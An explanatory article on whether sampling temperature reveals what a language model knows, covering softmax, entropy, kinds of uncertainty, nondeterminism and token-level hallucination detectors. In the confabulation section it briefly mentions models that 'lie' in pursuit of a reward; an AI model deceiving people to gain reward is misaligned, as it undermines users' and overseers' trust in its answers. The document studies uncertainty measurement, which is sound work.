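# Does sampling temperature carry information about what a language model knows?

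## Sampling, temperature and the kinds of uncertainty

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a large language model's output is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, and at a high temperature it picks less probable words more often. A model asked the same question ten times at an ordinary temperature may well give several different answers. The differences may suggest that the model doesn't know the answer, just as a jury will conclude that a witness doesn't know where an accident happened if he names a different street each time he is asked. Researchers have built a family of methods on this inference, mostly in the hope of catching false answers before anyone relies on them.

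A user or developer picks the temperature and could pick the same value for a model with perfect knowledge, so the value alone is not evidence of what a model knows. The model's probabilities for the next word come from its training. Differences between sampled answers depend on the temperature and these probabilities, so they reflect both the model and the choice of whoever configured it.

### From scores to words

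A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a further step has to turn them into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, give the standard formula, known as the softmax:

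p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The name "temperature" comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula gives the probability of each state of a physical system at a given temperature.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three next tokens are possible, with invented logits of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne.

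| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The logits are the same in every row, and changing T never changes the order of the tokens. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends on the gap between their logits divided by T. A gap of 1 makes Canberra 7.4 times as probable as Sydney at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2.

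To pick a token, the program draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose range contains it. At T = 1, Canberra's range runs from 0 to 0.665, Sydney's from 0.665 to 0.910, and Melbourne's from 0.910 to 1, so a draw of 0.7 yields Sydney. At T = 0.5, Canberra's range extends to 0.867, so the same draw yields Canberra. The program then adds the chosen token to the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Drawing an unlikely token near the start can therefore change the entire answer.

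Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. It is the limit of softmax sampling as T approaches 0. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T, so software usually decodes greedily when the temperature is set to 0.

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the cause to rounding. When computers add long lists of numbers, they make small rounding errors that depend on the order of addition, which in turn depends on how many requests the hardware is processing together. These errors slightly change the logits, which can change the top token when two are nearly tied. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-8B received the same prompt alone and in a batch of eight identical copies, and the two greedy outputs first differed at the 58th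 token. (Batches of 32 and 128 matched the lone run.) *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across hardware and batch settings with a standard deviation of up to 9%, and that the variation almost vanished when the computation used more precise numbers. A difference between two greedy runs does indicate a near tie somewhere in the text, but whether a near tie produces a difference depends on the hardware and batch size.

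Most systems also cut off part of the distribution before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus or top-p truncation, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together carry enough probability to derail a text, while always choosing the most probable continuation produces repetitive loops. Truncation makes it harder to estimate a model's uncertainty from samples. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, Melbourne drops out of the example above, and no number of samples would reveal that the model had given it a 9% chance.

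### Entropy

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is goes by the name of entropy. To compute it, multiply each probability by its own natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −sum_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is measured here in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.33, and a coin with two heads has 0. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With three outcomes, that maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

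The three rows of the table have entropies of 0.44, 0.83 and 1.02 nats. A user can therefore more than double the entropy by raising the temperature, without changing what the model has learned, so an entropy figure is hard to interpret without its temperature.

Whole answers are also too numerous to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens. Researchers therefore estimate the entropy of answers from a handful of samples, and they have to decide which answers count as the same. Semantic entropy, for instance, groups the samples by meaning first.

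### A forgotten fact and a fair coin

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the standard distinction between two kinds of uncertainty by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who has forgotten the word may give each answer a 50% chance, just as for the coin. But they could look the word up in a dictionary (it means "head"), whereas no available information would tell them how the coin will land. Uncertainty is epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge and more information could remove it, and aleatoric (from the Latin word for dice) if it would remain even with full knowledge.

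Both questions have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so entropy alone can't distinguish them. Two medical questions from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) show why the difference matters in practice. A model should say insulin when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and a spread of answers is a bad sign. But a model that varies between metformin and other standard drugs when asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes may be describing the state of medicine correctly.

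Attempts to measure epistemic uncertainty run into trouble because people use the term in two ways. Some mean disagreement among plausible models. If many models fit the available data about equally well but answer the same question differently, the data didn't settle the answer. Others mean the distance between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth. Tomov and colleagues define it this way, and so does *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), which compares the actual model with an ideal one that lacks nothing in data, design or training.

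Disagreement among models can be a poor measure of their distance from the truth. If every model in the collection learned from the same mistaken web pages, they will all agree on a wrong answer. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) combine both usages in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They treat the distance from the truth as the full epistemic uncertainty and split it into a part that disagreement reveals and a part that it misses because all the models share the error, for example because they are all too small to represent the right answer. Across several families of openly available models, they found that both parts shrink as models grow, but that the shared error shrinks faster. Disagreement should then capture a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty in larger models, but not all of it.

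Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner left with two candidate models, one in which the outcome is certain to be 1 and one in which it is certain to be 0. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if measured by how much the candidates disagree, but close to the minimum if measured by how many candidates remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover all the quantities researchers care about. They insist on separating how uncertain a model's predictions are from how well those predictions match reality. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how well the predictions match reality, but can most easily compute how uncertain they are.

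### What a new sample changes

When someone asks a model the same question again, the only thing that changes by design is the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of pseudo-random draws. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same. Some training methods inject randomness into the network itself, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that standard software switches this off after training. Ten samples therefore come from one distribution, not from the ten distributions that ten plausible models would supply.

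Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow the example of a weather forecaster who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from very little data. Suppose someone takes a forecast of 50% and draws "rain" or "no rain" from it at random a hundred times. About half the draws will be "rain" whether the forecast rested on decades of records or on a hunch, and a thousand more draws would not show which. To find out, one would have to ask other forecasters or look at the data.

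For this reason some researchers classify the variation between samples as aleatoric instead. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) uses that term for the entropy of a single model's outputs. It reserves "epistemic" for an average over all the other weights that the training data would have allowed, and notes that most work omits this part because it is so hard to estimate for models with billions of weights. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses the words in the same way. It estimates the epistemic part using models from different companies, since one model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. The measure of disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use is zero for ten samples from one model, however different the answers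 look, because all ten come from identical probabilities.

Resampling can reveal ignorance under some conditions. Training rewards a model for putting high probability on the text that comes next, so if the training data don't allow it to tell Canberra from Sydney as the capital of Australia, the best it can do is split its probability between them. A single distribution then reflects the missing knowledge. And if a question has exactly one right answer, any probability on other answers is probability of error, so a wide spread of meanings counts against the model. Variation is evidence of ignorance only when these conditions hold, and much of the dispute over sampling methods is about how often they do.

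### Confabulation

Resampling is best suited to exposing confabulations, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer is "sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed". In the paper's example, a model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes names a different mutant, KRAS G12D. Greedy decoding would hide this problem, since it would give the same one of the two answers almost every time, with no sign that the model could easily have given the other.

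Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition errors that a model makes consistently, whatever the seed, because it learned a common misconception from its training text. They also exclude cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward (the quotation marks are theirs) and cases in which its reasoning or generalisation fails systematically. All of these may look the same to the user, who sees a fluent but false sentence, and so they all came to be called "hallucination". But their causes differ, and a method based on variation cannot detect an error that recurs in every sample.

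### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty score can be good or bad in two separate respects, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives a 70% probability, about 70% are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Hamidieh and colleagues describe as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

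Suppose a method assigns uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three right ones. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A score can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. If a model gets 60 questions in 100 right and attaches "60%" to every answer, the figure is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language. This model is fully calibrated but would be useless for writing a sentence.

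A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. A model that gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, but the answers it gives 90% are never right. This fault is much easier to repair than a score that is the same for every answer. Anyone with a set of questions and known answers can measure how often the model is right at each confidence level and adjust its figures to match, but no such adjustment can make a constant score distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

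Entropies and counts of matching answers aren't probabilities that an answer is right, which is one reason studies of them use AUROC. A high AUROC shows that wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones, but not how likely an error is at a given entropy, such as 0.3 nats. The tests also usually count every wrong answer, whatever its cause, so a method that detected every confabulation could still have an AUROC well below 1 if the model had also learned many misconceptions.

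## What the temperature setting itself can reveal

Whether temperature carries information about what a model knows depends on what "temperature" means. The value of T, such as the 0.7 that a developer typed into a configuration file, reveals nothing about whether the model knows the answer to a particular question. "Temperature" could also mean how a model's distribution responds when T changes, since some distributions spread out quickly as T rises and others hardly change. That response depends on the model, but anyone can calculate it from the probabilities at T = 1. Finally, it could mean the variation between answers sampled at one fixed T, which most methods for detecting wrong answers rely on. This variation can reveal something about what the model knows, if one knows T and allows for it.

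### The value of T

The argument that the temperature value, T, reveals nothing about what a model knows has three premises: the operator (the person or company running the model) chooses T, T is the same for every question, and the software applies T only after the model has computed its logits. If these all hold, T is a constant, so it can't distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it can't. As an uncertainty score, it would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Keeling and Street (2024) make a related point about credences, or degrees of belief, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. If a language model has credences at all, they are presumably in its weights, whereas temperature is set from outside.

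Users can't always choose the temperature, so the first premise needs a small correction. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested temperature 0 from every model it tested and found that some, including OpenAI's reasoning models, reject the parameter, and that three accept it but ignore it. In these cases the provider has chosen the sampling settings, and the user may not know them. The argument still holds, because the provider didn't choose them by checking whether the model knew the answer. A temperature fitted to labelled examples is a partial exception, because it measures how over- or underconfident a model is on average, but it is still one number for all the questions.

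The second premise is true of ordinary use but not of every system. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) surveys methods that pick a temperature for each prompt or even each token. T might then be higher on questions that are hard for the model, but some other component must first have estimated the difficulty, and T only reflects that estimate.

The third premise is strictly true only of the first token, because each token drawn affects the later logits. In the earlier example, the chance of drawing Sydney as the capital of Australia is 12% at T = 0.5 and 31% at T = 2, so T can affect whether an answer is right. Someone who learns that T was 2 has reason to expect more errors overall but cannot tell which answers contain them.

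Over the usual range of settings, even the overall effect can be tiny. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The researchers tested four models at T = 1 and again at T = 0, keeping everything else the same. The models had to answer from memory, and an answer counted as complete recall only if it gave all the documented versions and nothing false.

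| Model | Complete recall at T = 1 | Complete recall at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.00% | 15.81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.66% | 20.93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.67% | 22.49% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.79% | 11.33% |

The largest change, 0.46 percentage points, amounts to about five questions, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The share of answers that were wrong or showed no recall moved by at most 1.4 points. We would expect this if the models' memory of these facts is in the weights and temperature only affects how the program reads it out. But the percentages are averages, so they would look the same if many individual answers had changed and the gains and losses cancelled out.

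The result also doesn't extend to extreme settings. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions at temperatures from 0.075 to 4.2, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each temperature. On nearly every question, the success rate eventually fell towards zero as the temperature rose. A model sampled at T = 4 has the same knowledge as at T = 1, but very little of it appears in its answers.

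### How the distribution responds to T

The distribution's response to a change in T depends on the logits, and therefore on the model. To see how, write Z for the sum of exp(z_j / T) over the whole vocabulary, and μ for the average logit, weighting each token by its probability at temperature T. Since ln p_i = z_i/T − ln Z, the entropy is

H = ln Z − μ/T

The derivation needs two derivatives:

d(ln Z)/dT = −μ/T²

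dμ/dT = −Var(z)/T²

Var(z) is the variance of the logits, again weighted by the probabilities at temperature T. The second derivative is negative because raising T moves probability from tokens with high logits to tokens with low ones, which pulls the average down. Differentiating H gives

dH/dT = −μ/T² + Var(z)/T³ + μ/T² = Var(z)/T³

A variance can't be negative, so the entropy of a next-token distribution never falls as T rises. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove this in terms of 1/T and extend it to many other measures of spread. In the example of the Australian capital, the entropy grows at 1.27 nats per unit of T at T = 0.5, 0.42 at T = 1 and only 0.07 at T = 2, where the three cities' probabilities are already fairly close to equal.

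Different distributions have different variances, so changing T can reverse which of two questions looks more uncertain. Suppose that on one question the model's distribution C puts 50% on each of two tokens, and on another its distribution D puts 90% on one token and 0.01% on each of 1,000 others.

| Temperature | Entropy of C (nats) | Entropy of D (nats) | Top token's probability in D |
|---|---|---|---|
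| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.0002 | 99.999% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 6.60 | 8.7% |

C's entropy doesn't change with temperature, because its two logits are equal and their variance is zero. D's logits have a variance of about 7.5 at T = 1, so its entropy rises steeply. The two entropies are equal at about T = 0.95. A system that sends the question with the higher entropy to a human checker would therefore send D at T = 1 and C at T = 0.9, even though the model and its logits are the same.

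Temperature never changes the order of the tokens within one distribution, but it can change how entropy ranks the questions, and AUROC depends entirely on that ranking. In this example, the lower temperature gives the more useful ranking. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the top answer is right 90% of the time under D and only half the time under C, so C is the one to check. At T = 1, however, entropy is higher for D because its thousand negligible probabilities together add a lot of entropy.

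Sampling a single token at several temperatures to see how quickly the answers spread out adds no information beyond the full distribution at T = 1. Mattei and Loureiro show that one can get the distribution at any other temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Every number in the table above can be calculated this way from the row for T = 1, without running the model again. Sampling at several temperatures could still help someone who can't see the probabilities estimate them indirectly.

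The rule that entropy rises with T also applies only to single tokens, so a higher temperature does not guarantee that whole answers will be more varied. Mattei and Loureiro give a counterexample with a text of two tokens, each of which can be A or B. At T = 1, the first token is A with probability 51%. After an A, the second token is split 51% to 49%, but after a B, one symbol has a probability of 99%. The entropy of the whole text falls from about 1.077 nats at T = 0.1 to 1.053 nats at T = 0.5. This happens because the first token is A about 60% of the time at T = 0.1 but only 52% of the time at T = 0.5, so more texts start with B, after which the second token is nearly certain. The effect is small in this example, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real language models.

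### Temperature 1 as a reference point

If a model answers "David Fincher" 95 of the 100 times it is asked who directed *Fight Club*, researchers often infer that it is about 95% confident. Keeling and Street object that the count depends on the temperature the user picked. For example, a 70/30 split between two one-token answers at T = 1 becomes 84/16 at T = 0.5 and 60/40 at T = 2. Truncation can also distort the count, since a top-p value close to 0 would make the answers agree almost regardless of the model's probabilities.

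Keeling and Street also reply to their own objection. Training normally uses T = 1, so the probabilities at T = 1 are the ones that training adjusted to fit the data. This is a reason to treat T = 1, rather than 0.5 or 2, as the natural setting. By the same reasoning, one should sample with p = 1, which removes nothing. They think this deals with the distortion but doesn't show that the spread of answers measures confidence. Showing that would require explaining why a model's degree of belief should be reflected in how often it gives each answer, and they hadn't found such an explanation.

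Many interfaces use T = 1 as the standard for reporting log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, point out that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, typically compute them from the raw logits, whatever temperature is used to pick tokens. In the Australian example at T = 0.5, the program would pick Canberra with a probability of 87%, but the interface would report the logarithm of 66.5%.

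When the reported token probabilities are calculated before temperature is applied, a developer can keep the temperature T low for steady answers and still use those probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty. The reported probabilities still depend partly on T, because T affects which tokens end up in the text, and the model computes each later distribution from that text. They also differ from the actual chances of drawing each token unless T is 1.

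Interfaces also return only the most probable tokens, up to 20 in OpenAI's case. For most tokens this loses very little. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from one Mistral model and found that the ten most probable candidates usually left out less than 0.01% of the probability. Distribution D would be an exception, because its top 20 tokens account for only about 0.11 of its 1.02 nats. A developer who could see only those tokens would rank D as less uncertain than C, even at T = 1.

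### Repeatable answers at temperature 0

At T = 0, decoding always picks the most probable token, however narrow its lead. A model that puts 99.9% on its top answer and a model that puts 50.1% on it will therefore both give that answer every time, apart from rounding errors. Someone who gets the same answer ten times at this setting has learned which token ranked first at each step, but not by how much.

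At T = 0, every attempt at a question gives the same answer, so the success rate is either 0 or 1. Orly and colleagues found a sizeable group of questions on which the answer at T = 0 was wrong but a little randomness was enough to produce the right one, often with a high success rate. Ten attempts at T = 0 on one of these questions would all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would be misleading because the model could produce the right answer at a slightly higher temperature.

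Rounding errors do make some answers vary even at T = 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation to changes in the batch of requests that the hardware processes together. It rejects the common explanation that answers vary because the many processors on a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. The calculations that produce the logits give the same result each time if the batch is exactly the same, but the batch changes with how many other people are using the service, which no user can see or control. The lab sent 1,000 identical requests at T = 0 to a large Qwen model and, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), got 80 different texts, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000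 texts were identical.

Measurements in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* suggest that sending a request several times at T = 0 and treating any difference as a sign of uncertainty would miss most near ties. The study compared the top token at 32,640 points in a set of texts when a small Qwen model processed each text alone and when it processed them in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 points, all of which had their top two logits less than 0.05 apart, meaning the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. But 1,405 points had a gap that small, so the comparison missed more than 95% of the near ties.

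The length of the text can affect whether a near tie shows up. In another of the study's tests, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the points in 256-token texts and at none in 512-token texts. The rounding errors were, if anything, slightly smaller where the model's entropy was high. So agreement between two runs at T = 0 is hardly evidence of anything, and a difference may come from a near tie between two ways of phrasing the same fact.

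The same rounding errors affect sampling at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities shifted between graphics chips and batch sizes, and that these shifts could change the generated text considerably when T was above 0. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 shifted less. Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer twice, because a small shift can move the boundary between two tokens' ranges past the random draw and change which token is chosen.

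### Asking a model for its own temperature

The model doesn't receive T as an input, but it can process its own output, which contains traces of T. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) tried to get Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to use these traces. When they just asked it to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At T = 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At T = 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH".

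Comșa and Shanahan regard this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report, so the report was accurate for the right reason. They were making a conceptual point and didn't measure how often the model was right, though they note that it was sometimes wrong.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, doubt that this counts as introspection. They compare it to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could using no more computation.

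Two experiments tested whether two GPT and two Gemini models could judge the temperature at which a sentence was generated. In the first, the models wrote a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. They nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In the second, each model judged whether its own sentences and those of other models were generated at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). The models did no better than chance with either set of sentences, and they were no better at judging their own than at judging each other's.

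These results fit the thermometer comparison well. The models seem to have learned the common claim that high temperatures make text more creative, and to apply it to whatever text they are given. If the user asked for something strange, they mistake the strangeness for a sign of high temperature. Song and colleagues point out that larger or specially trained models might do better, and the four they tested are from 2024 and 2025.

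Measuring the temperature from outside works better. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimated it from the probabilities a language model assigns to each token of a finished text. For most models, the estimate was close to the true setting when the same model had written the text. Some could also estimate the temperature of other models' texts, especially those from their own family. The method works poorly at low temperatures, where nearly every token is the most probable one and a text written at T = 0.1 looks much like one written at T = 0.2. It has the advantage of using the exact probabilities, whereas the models that Song and colleagues tested had to judge from the wording of a single sentence.

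## Uncertainty measured on tokens

The uncertainty measures that need the least compute use only the probabilities a model already computes as it writes an answer. Most need only one answer, and none needs a separate program to judge what an answer means. Interfaces usually report these probabilities at T = 1, and the examples below use that setting.

### From one token to a whole answer

Token entropy describes the model's whole distribution at one position in the text, while the probability of the chosen token describes only that token. Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln p, called the surprisal. In the example of the Australian capital, the token entropy is 0.83 nats whichever token the program draws, but the surprisal is 0.41 nats if it draws Canberra and 2.41 nats if it draws Melbourne. Token entropy is the average surprisal over all possible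 draws.

The probability of a whole answer s is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

ln p(s) = sum_i ln p(s_i | s_1, ..., s_(i−1))

An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02.

Predictive entropy covers all the answers the model could give:

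H = −sum_s p(s) ln p(s)

Researchers estimate it by sampling a few answers and averaging their values of −ln p(s). The estimate is rough, because, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain in *Semantic Uncertainty*, improbable answers with very large values dominate the average. Predictive entropy also equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over all answers, so whatever distorts token entropy distorts predictive entropy too. (The name is not settled. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), for instance, uses "predictive entropy" for the entropy of a single token's distribution.)

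Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp(−ln p(s) / N)

N is the number of tokens. The three-token answer above has a perplexity of 1.41. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step.

### The effect of length

Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by at most one. The table shows the effect when every token has a probability of 0.9.

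| Tokens | Probability of the answer | −ln p(s) | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.11 | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 10.54 | 0.105 | 1.11 |

By total surprisal, the longest answer is twenty times as uncertain as the shortest, although the model assigned the same probability to every token in both. A system that sent low-probability answers to a human checker would mostly send long ones.

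The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Perplexity and mean token entropy, the average of the token entropies along an answer, already normalise for length. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls normalisation a heuristic, and Kuhn and colleagues write that it has "little theoretical justification". In their view, anyone who normalises assumes that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length.

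The normalised figure also isn't the probability of anything. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, and one answer has one token and the other has four, their normalised probabilities are 0.5 and 0.84, which add up to 1.34. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) acknowledges that the model doesn't sample from the normalised probabilities, but still recommends them for long answers because the raw probabilities become tiny. Its normalised score did best in a test with answers averaging 1,740 tokens.

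Other tests give mixed results on whether normalisation helps. Kuhn and colleagues found that it helped on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, but made no difference on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are mostly single words or short phrases. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), normalisation lowered the average AUROC from 0.675 to 0.644 across four chat models and two sets of questions. *TokUR* (2025) found that normalising the log-likelihood made it worse at detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. On those problems, counting the tokens and trusting shorter solutions more was already a competitive method.

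The results are easier to reconcile if length is only sometimes evidence of error. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) measured how both uncertainty and quality change with length. In translation, where output length depends mainly on the length of the source sentence, quality hardly changed with length. In school mathematics, longer solutions were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps. Dividing uncertainty by length therefore discards evidence of error in mathematics, while in translation it removes variation that has little to do with quality.

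Averaging over tokens doesn't fully remove the effect of length. When Llama 3.1 8B translated German into English, longer translations looked less certain by total probability but more certain by perplexity and mean token entropy. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, and subtract the prediction from the actual score. Where length does predict quality, they use labelled examples to add that part back. To test the correction, they discarded the most uncertain outputs first and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is a perfect ordering. On one set of Russian translations by the same Llama model, the best result on this scale rose from 0.45 to 0.59. Some other sets showed little or no gain.

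### Wording and filler

A second problem would remain even if all answers had the same length. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with two invented models that answer the question "What is the capital of France?"

| First model | Second model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 0.5 |
| Rome | It's Paris | 0.4 |
| London | London | 0.1 |

The predictive entropy is 0.94 nats for both models because the formula treats any two different strings as different outcomes. But the second model's answer is Paris 90% of the time. Adding the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" before computing the entropy gives 0.33 nats, which better describes the model's uncertainty about the capital.

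Token entropy has the same fault. The second model's first token is "Paris", "It" or "London". The entropy is again 0.94 nats, mostly from the choice between a one-word answer and a sentence. Length normalisation adds another distortion. If "It's Paris" takes three tokens, its perplexity is 1.36, while the perplexity of "Paris" is 2. The sentence then looks more certain than the single word, although it is less probable and makes the same claim.

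In longer answers, most of the tokens are filler, but the sums and averages give each of them as much weight as the token that carries the answer. Suppose one token in a twenty-token answer names a city and has a probability of 0.5, while the other nineteen have 0.99, for a total surprisal of 0.88. In a second answer, all twenty tokens have a probability of 0.95 because the model could have phrased everything slightly differently, and the total is 1.03. Both the total and the average rank the second answer as less certain, even though the model is guessing between cities in the first.

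Duan and colleagues looked for this problem in real answers. They deleted each token in turn and used a separate model to measure how much the meaning changed. Deleting "density" from the answer "density of an object" destroys its meaning, yet "of" had an extremely high surprisal. When OPT-13B, an older model, answered questions from CoQA, tokens that hardly affected the meaning contributed most of the total surprisal.

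Weighting each token's surprisal by its effect on the meaning raised the average AUROC to 0.678, from 0.644 for the length-normalised score, which weights all tokens equally. But simply summing the surprisals already gave 0.675. A version that instead gave more credit to answers resembling the model's other answers reached 0.727. So identifying the important words seems less useful than checking whether the model would have said something else.

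### A detector for short answers

Despite these defects, token entropy can detect many wrong answers if the answers are short. Moslonka and colleagues built a detector that needs only one answer and the 15 most probable tokens at each position. Its basic score, the entropy production rate, is the mean token entropy computed from those 15 candidates. (They measure it in bits, each worth 0.69 nats, which doesn't affect the AUROC.)

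They also trained a second version on answers labelled right or wrong. It learns a separate weight for the contribution of the most probable token, the second most probable and so on. For each rank it uses both the average and the largest contribution over the answer, so a single uncertain name can raise the score even among many confident filler words.

The researchers tested both versions on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, two sets of factual questions. Another language model marked the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

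| Model | TriviaQA, basic | TriviaQA, trained | WebQuestions, basic | WebQuestions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.625 | 0.648 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4 | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.652 | 0.666 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.726 |

The basic score needs no training, so its results on TriviaQA show that token entropy itself separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On three of the four models, it also beat a method that compares ten sampled answers, though by only 0.003 on Ministral-8B. The trained version used only TriviaQA for training, and its lower scores on WebQuestions suggest that developers should test such a detector on their own kind of question before relying on it.

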